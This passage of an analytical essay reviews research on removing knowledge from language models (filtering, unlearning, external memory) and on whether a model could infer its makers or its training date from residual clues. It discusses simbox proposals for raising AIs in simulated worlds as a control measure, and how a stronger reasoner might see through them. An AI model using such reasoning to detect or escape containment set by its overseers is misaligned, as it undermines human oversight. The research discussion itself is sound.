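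| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 54.0% |

Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 16 points to less than 2. Selecting the timeless questions had hardly changed the scores, so rewriting them in old prose accounts for most of the difference. The old prose presumably disadvantaged the modern models, as modern prose had disadvantaged talkie, so a fair comparison would probably fall between the two columns. Either way, missing everything after 1930 does not seem to have reduced talkie's everyday common sense much.

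Levine and colleagues tested whether such a model can reach knowledge from after its cutoff. They gave vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The researchers take this to suggest an understanding of inverse functions. I think it is weak evidence, since a one-character change is not hard to find in 100 attempts.

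Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether a model can arrive at later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they give no result for such a test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained up to 1911 could find general relativity. The GPT-1900 card mentions a later training stage for "discovery" but also gives no result.

Even a small leak could spoil this test. As with the apple on the webcam, much of the difficulty is picking out the right hypothesis, and one stray sentence about curved space could do that for the model. The examiner can also give the hypothesis away by asking the question that turned out to be important.

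### Leaving out a topic

A filter can also select by subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models with little knowledge of one hazardous area of biology that were otherwise normal. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them.

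They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each. The filtered models did no better than chance on the filtered topic when they had to judge each possible answer on its own. They showed no apparent loss on 53 other school and university subjects, common sense about physical objects, or two tests of ordinary language. The researchers had deliberately removed too much text rather than too little, so this is good evidence that a model of this size can lack knowledge of one topic without getting worse at others.

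It was hard to check that the knowledge was missing, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test for the topic scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers had to drop the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. This is a weakness in a safety measure but desirable in a learner that has to study a new world, because such a learner should lack the old facts and still be able to use new ones that it reads.

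Filtering works for a topic with its own vocabulary, but facts about the Earth don't have one. A filter would have to remove every sentence that depends on the length of the day, the seasons, the pressure at sea level or the pull of gravity, which would leave little ordinary writing. The models were also far from the strongest of their time, and a stronger one might be able to infer the missing facts from what it kept.

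### Is unlearned knowledge gone?

Changing the filter means training a new model from scratch. Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it a little further, so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be the most durable such method. It needs one collection of text on the unwanted topic and another on harmless subjects. It adds small trainable matrices to several layers and adjusts them towards two goals:

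- on harmless text, the network's internal numbers should stay as they were
- on the unwanted topic, they should end up at right angles to their old values, so that later layers cannot use them

Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on direct questions, and its effects on other abilities were similarly minor. But after further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of it, while the filtered models did not.

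If the articles had taught the missing facts, the filtered models would have learned them too. Circuit breaking must therefore have only suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that other methods for making models resist such changes also fail, usually within a few hundred steps of further training. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the topic itself.

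They also tried to overwrite the knowledge by training models on false documents about the topic. This often improved the models' scores on the real questions, perhaps because even false documents taught them how such questions and answers usually look.

Unlearning can also miss material unlike the examples used to guide it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that switches off individual weights, chosen with the help of a list of memorised passages. On a separate set of similar passages, the method cut the share that the model could recite word for word from 99.9% to 6%. But the model could still recite 60% of a set of famous quotations, a different kind of text. Someone who wanted a model to forget its origin would have to think of every kind of clue in advance.

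### Separating memory from reasoning inside the weights

Merullo and colleagues looked for a way to remove memorised text from a network without listing it. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the network's error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

Suppose one direction matters for all of 10,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each. Another is used only to recite a single memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the shared direction has a curvature of 1 and the memorising one has a curvature of only 0.01. The memorising direction is therefore almost flat on average, even though it is sharply curved for its own passage, and one can find it without knowing which passage that is.

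The researchers split the weights of a layer into components, each of which reads one pattern in the layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. They estimate a component's average curvature as

(mean squared strength of the input pattern) × (mean squared error signal along the output pattern)

The error signal is the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. The method ranks the components by this product, keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The researchers applied it to three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They didn't need a list of memorised text to choose which components to remove, although they did use some to choose the layers.

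This is how much of the original model's score remained on each kind of task:

| Task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The results are mostly what one would hope for, since the model could still reason but recited almost nothing. However, its perplexity on ordinary text rose 20%, from 19.0 to 22.8.

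Arithmetic is the exception, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the science. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned in the same words as the original and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised its sums, or else that precise calculation needs components that few other tasks use, but their results don't settle which.

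The scores above 100% also deserve some caution. The paper's example of improved logical reasoning is the expression "False or not (True) and False". The correct answer is False, and only the edited model gives it. But it groups the terms wrongly, as "(False or not (True)) and False", which is False whatever the value of the first bracket. It also evaluates that bracket as True, a mistake the original model makes too, but the wrong grouping keeps this mistake from changing the answer. One example is weak evidence about the average, but it shows that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

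Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model could name a country's largest city nearly as well as before, but its score for naming the head of a company fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and expect that some would return after further training.

### Facts in a separate store

A more radical design would keep most facts out of the network from the start. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has popularised the term "cognitive core" for a small model that lacks most encyclopedic knowledge but can reason and look up what it needs. Researchers have built small models that partly fit this description.

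*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) stores particular facts in an external database. A sentence about Napoleon's birth contains both general knowledge, such as that people have mothers and are born somewhere, and particular values, such as "Ajaccio". An annotating program went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, stored 54.6 million such values in the database, and inserted a lookup before each one. Training did not reward the model for predicting the values that lookups returned, but the model did learn when to look up a value and how to continue the sentence afterwards.

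On a test of writing short biographies, a model with 382 million parameters got 31.9% of its statements right using the database. A model of the same size trained on the same text in the usual way got 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, got 34.0%. The database helped less with completing factual statements, raising the score from 52.0% to 58.1%. On five tests of language understanding, the lookup models did about as well as ordinary ones. Deleting a fact from the database removed it from the model's answers without further training or harm to its general performance.

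The ordinary model in this comparison is a separate model, so the scores don't show how much the lookup model could still answer without its database, or how many facts had entered its weights anyway.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, do give scores with and without the relevant store. Their store holds extra weights rather than sentences. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by subject, then split every group into 16 three times over, ending with 65,536 groups. Each group at the levels they use has its own block of weights. For each text, the program finds the closest group at each level and attaches the matching blocks to a small core model. Training adjusts the core on every text but adjusts each block only on texts about its subject, so other subjects do not overwrite what the block has stored.

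For a fair comparison, they also trained a generic block of the same total size, which is the same for every text:

| Size of the core | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, matching blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, matching blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

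Without the matching blocks, the models lose about 4 points on the tests that need specific knowledge and less than 1 on the others. In another test, the 410-million-parameter model had to give the atomic numbers of the elements. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the store reduced its accuracy from 70% to 20%.

But the core still has its facts. With the generic block, it scores 41.8% on specific knowledge, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary 410-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. The store adds rare facts to a core that already holds about as many as an ordinary model. The core also scores 2.3 points higher than the ordinary model on common knowledge, which Pouransari and colleagues attribute to moving rare facts elsewhere. That may be right, but the generic block also gives the core 50 million more parameters. Their common-knowledge tests mostly cover reading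 and working out what words refer to, and Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

### General knowledge is not the same as common knowledge

None of these methods separates general knowledge from particular facts. Each uses some other property that is easier to detect, and so removes some general knowledge and leaves many particular facts in place:

| Method | What decides whether knowledge goes | General knowledge it can remove | Particular facts it can leave |
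|---|---|---|---|
| Date cutoff | When someone wrote it down | General relativity, for a 1913 cutoff | Anything about the Earth that people knew in 1913 |
| Topic filter | The words around it | The principles of the topic | Almost everything on other topics |
| Unlearning | Whether it resembles the listed text | Principles in the listed text | Whatever the list leaves out |
| Cutting by curvature | How few inputs use it | Arithmetic | The largest city of a country |
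| Separate memory blocks | How rare it is | Atomic numbers of rare elements | Well-known people and places |

Atomic numbers are the same on every planet, but people seldom write about the rarer elements. With the matching blocks, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the rarest group rose from 17% to 83%. The strength of Earth's gravity, by contrast, is a local fact that appears in many school exercises. It would probably survive the cut by curvature if the cut treats it like other common facts.

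The database of Zhao and colleagues comes closest to the right division, since its entries are mostly about named people, places and things. But it would miss a fact like the 9.8 in a worked problem about a falling stone unless the annotating program treated the Earth as an entity whose gravity could be looked up. The previous examples of laws with local constants suggest that the database would often miss such facts.

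General ability has survived the loss of some facts, but the evidence covers only certain abilities. It is strongest for understanding ordinary language and everyday common sense, which held up under filtering, in talkie, and in the models with external stores. The evidence for logical reasoning comes mainly from the edited OLMo-2. That model got worse at arithmetic, but talkie scored similarly to its twin on numerical tasks, which suggests that the way the researchers cut OLMo-2's weights caused the decline and that a model doesn't need modern facts to handle numbers.

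There is little evidence on this for science itself. The closest test is ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles and games. On its easier part, talkie scored 55.8% before chat training, TypewriterLM 43.3%, GPT-2 XL 50.8% and Qwen3-4B 77.4%. Talkie is much larger than Qwen but was trained on older and dirtier text, so we can't tell from the gap how much the missing facts lowered its score. The questions also mix general principles with facts about the Earth, and all these models had read a lot about the Earth. A direct test would remove those facts and then ask the model to solve mechanics problems set on a planet it had never read about.

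## Can a learner work out its origin from the general knowledge it keeps?

Removing every statement about the Earth from a textbook may not be enough, because a reader may be able to calculate what the editor removed. Imagine that two exercises survive the editing. In one, a pendulum 1 metre long takes 2 seconds to swing out and back. In the other, a satellite just above the surface of an unnamed planet takes 84 minutes to circle it. Both times follow the same formula,

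T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the strength of gravity at the surface and L is the length of the pendulum or the radius of the planet. The pendulum gives a g of 9.87 m/s². If the satellite circles the same planet, its 84 minutes give a radius of about 6,350 km, and Newton's GM/R² then gives a mass of about 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg. Both figures are within 1% of the Earth's.

The reader used only general laws and two exercises that an editor could easily overlook, but it had to guess that both exercises describe one planet and that the book's authors lived there. A hundred exercises that all imply the same g would make those guesses much more likely to be right.

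In 2010 a LessWrong commenter gave up on designing a "human-blind" AI, one that knows nothing about people, for a similar reason. Even in a very simple world unlike ours, the AI might read its own source code, or at least observe its own behaviour. A program that large could contain a lot of information about how clever its authors were and how they thought. The commenter did not know how anyone would use this information, but could not rule out that an AI would find a way.

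Another user doubted that an AI must have such access, and compared the idea to a brain in a vat working out its own anatomy by introspection. People can't count their neurons by thinking about them, but language models do have some knowledge of their own behaviour. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models fine-tuned to prefer risky options could report that they were risky. That is much less than knowing who trained them and why.

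### What the makers leave behind

The same worry applies to everything else a learner receives from its makers. Each kind of trace has an innocent explanation or a limit:

| Trace | What it might reveal | Why it may reveal little |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The size of the makers' bodies and tools | An editor can convert them to multiples of natural constants |
| Notation, such as counting in tens | The number of their fingers | Some human societies counted in twenties or sixties |
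| Choice of problems, such as friction and air resistance | Life on solid ground under an atmosphere | A great many planets may have both |
| Gaps | That somebody removed something | The missing fact could have many values |
| The learner's own design | The computers and methods its makers had | Different makers might arrive at the same design |

Gaps in a learner's book can be strong evidence that someone edited it, but almost no evidence of which planet the editor had in mind. Suppose that each of the 20 chapters in an ordinary physics book has a 90% chance of mentioning an actual planet. If the chapters are independent, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 10²⁰. A learner that knew this and found no actual planet in its own book would be almost certain that the book was not an ordinary one, and could infer that someone had probably edited it.

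### Five clues and a thousand makers

Weak clues can combine into strong evidence. A learner might consider 1,000 kinds of maker equally likely, including humans, and then find five clues that are each four times as likely if humans made the learner as if another kind of maker did. If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4⁵ = 1,024. The prior odds on humans were 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%.

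The first clue raised the probability only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Each clue supplies 2 bits of evidence, and it takes about 10 bits to bring one maker among 1,000 to even odds. Eight more independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability to 99.6%.

But clues about makers are seldom independent. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 makers, including humans, have ten fingers. All 250, and no others, count in tens, divide their units by ten, write fractions as decimals, express proportions in hundredths and group their years into decades. Each of these habits has a likelihood ratio of about 4 on its own. Together they still leave all 250 makers possible, so the probability that the makers are human is 1 in 250, the same as after the first clue.

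Clues can also be partly dependent. Suppose humans always leave all five clues, and each clue after the first has an even chance of following automatically from the first. Another maker that left the first clue leaves each later one with a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. Each later clue therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and the total for all five is 4 × 1.6⁴, or about 26.

| Relation between the five clues | Combined ratio | Probability of human makers |
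|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 | 51% |
| Each later clue has an even chance of following from the first | 26 | 2.6% |
| All have the same cause | 4 | 0.4% |

The example also gives the learner a complete list of makers and a ratio for every clue. A real learner would have to work out both. To judge how likely an unfamiliar creature is to count in tens, it would need to know how bodies and cultures shape arithmetic, and even people have only their own species as evidence. It could try simulating how various creatures evolve and come to write textbooks, but that would take vastly more computation than the pendulum problem. Some facts about its origin therefore take little computation to recover, while others may be beyond any realistic computer even if the evidence is there.

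### An unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can piece together a fact that no single training example contains. They wanted to know whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge censored from its training text. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples of distances and directions, mostly between these places and known cities at least 2,000 km away. Each distance included a random error of up to 200 km.

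The researchers then asked which city each label stood for. The model answered without access to the training examples and without reasoning in writing first. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten trained copies. It could also combine this inference with prior knowledge. When asked which of five foods people commonly eat in a hidden city, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, even though the other four came from nearby countries. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5.

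When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it did no better than its baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned model inferred the cities during training, although a model that could reason in writing might have made better use of the prompt.

The five cities were favourable cases. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The data were probably good enough to distinguish the two cities, which are some 350 km apart, since errors of up to 200 km average out to about 5 km over 500 distances. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's strong prior in favour of famous cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A learner trying to identify its makers might likewise choose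 the candidate most prominent in its general knowledge.

The model also had help that a learner investigating its own origin would lack. The prompt explained that a navigation company had given cities code numbers, so the model knew it was looking for a city, and it already knew of Paris. Every example carried the label of the place it described. In a harder task without such labels, models had to identify a pair of arithmetic rules from numbers the rules had generated. They beat the baseline but still did poorly. Traces of a learner's makers are also unlabeled, and they are mixed with a great deal of irrelevant material.

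GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines another kind of inference, whether models use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. It suggests that such inference could explain an earlier finding that models learn more from a source once other training data have confirmed its claims. To favor such sources, a model must learn something about where its information came from, namely which sources are reliable.

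### Old bird names and verb tenses

Names can be clues to a period. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century bird names that have since gone out of use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century even on unrelated subjects, for instance citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that fitted one historical figure, none of which was enough to identify him on its own, and the model took on his character.

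Both results show a model combining clues that mean little separately. But the model with the bird names picked the period the names came from, which was wrong for the model itself because its developers built it in the twenty-first century. It may also have been playing a part rather than inferring its own origin.

A model's use of verb tense gives a more direct clue to its real origin, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and recorded the probability of "was", "is", "will" and similar verbs as the next word. They then looked for the first year in which present and future forms were more likely than past forms. Across 13 models that had not had chat training, this year differed from the true end of the training data by an average of ten months.

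The models could not report the date nearly so well. These are the results for two sizes of OLMo2, whose main training data ended in December 2023:

| Model | Year implied by verb tenses | Year given when asked, before chat training | Year given when asked, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2023 | 2011, with a spread of 15 years | 2023 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2024 | 2016, with a spread of 3.8 years | 2023 |

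A learner can hold evidence of its origin without being able to use it. Before chat training, an outsider could extract the date from the model by trying one year after another, but the model answered wrongly when asked directly. Treutlein's group saw something similar with biased coins. They trained some models on coins that landed on their favoured side 70% of the time and others on coins that did so 80% of the time. Every model gave 80% as the more probable answer, but the models trained on the 80% coins gave it a higher probability, so the researchers could sort 22 of 24 models correctly by comparing their probabilities.

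That may change with a little more training. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the chat training of the smaller OLMo2 without any example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which removed every recent year. The model still settled on 2021, presumably by drawing on its earlier training.

A model can adopt a new date and still use verb tenses that fit the old one. After training with a stated year in its instructions, the smaller model gave whatever year the researchers specified in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The most adaptable of the other models tested changed its tenses correctly in 53% of cases. Someone who wanted to remove the date from a model's training text would have to deal with the tenses of an enormous number of sentences as well as the dates.

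### Growing up in a world without computers

All these models had read about cities, birds and centuries beforehand, so they only had to choose among possibilities they already knew. Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes AIs that would lack even the possibilities. They would grow up in simulated societies, where researchers could observe how they treated one another. Cannell specifies what they would and would not know:

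- they would learn everything from the simulated world
- its societies would have little technology, and perhaps magic instead
- their languages would have no words for computation or simulation
- their senses would suit the simulated physics, so that even a cartoon world would look real to them
- their religions, if any, would preferably not promise rewards in an afterlife for treating others well

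Cannell argues that a mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes. On this view, a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. The examples also count slightly against the argument. Cannell grants in a footnote that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that some Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements, believed in something like it. Cultures without computers have often concluded that somebody made the world, but they have disagreed widely about who, as we would expect if the idea of a maker is easy to reach and the evidence fits many makers.

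Another LessWrong user posted a variant in 2023 that would leave out computers, programming and AI, but keep adapted human writing on logic, mathematics and reasoning. Paid writers would produce the rest with the help of language models, and three other people would check each text. The world would have its own creation story. Commenters pointed out that magic could replace programming, but the author thought this would give the AI too many clues that its world ran on a computer.

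Both designs would contain traces of their makers. Human mathematics includes the notation and problems that humans favour. Cannell wants the magic to have counterparts of nuclear weapons and nanotechnology, so what it makes possible would reflect the makers' own technology. But an AI that grew up with these things would have nothing to compare them with, so it would probably regard them as ordinary features of its world, just as a child who has only ever counted in tens sees nothing odd about ten.

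### Does a better reasoner always find out?

One critic of such plans argues that the truth becomes harder to hide as the AI's understanding grows. Whenever the AI generalises an idea or combines two in a new way, the result may reflect some part of the hidden truth, including parts the designers thought harmless. An AI raised in the video game Minecraft might wonder where the English signs come from. It might also notice that its world is too small to plausibly explain how it came to exist.

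The critic adds that Minecraft's program is probably longer than the laws of physics. If so, a learner that favours short descriptions might find it simpler to suppose that someone in a world with short laws made the game than to accept the game's rules as basic. This depends on how many bits are needed to describe the makers, and the critic is not sure the argument works. Leaving out the word "computer" may not help for long either, since Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one.

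Cannell replies that data and computing power limit what any real agent can infer. He accepts that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations, but estimates that the internal simulations would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation. Even then, its conclusions might be vague. A superintelligence that knew only an Atari game could imagine a world with humans only as one of a vast number of possible worlds, most of them full of aliens.

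Information theory supports part of this reply. Thinking about data can't add information about its source, so even the cleverest reasoner can't use the data to choose between two makers who were equally likely to produce exactly that world. But a simulated society rich enough to raise an intelligent agent would contain billions of bits, and ten suitable bits are enough to pick one maker out of a thousand. For a world of that size, Cannell's argument about computation is therefore stronger than his argument about data.

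Better reasoning can also make a learner less sure of its origin. With the five habits of ten-fingered makers, a naive learner multiplies the ratios and becomes 51% confident that humans made it. A better learner realises that all five habits come from having ten fingers, and goes back to 0.4%.
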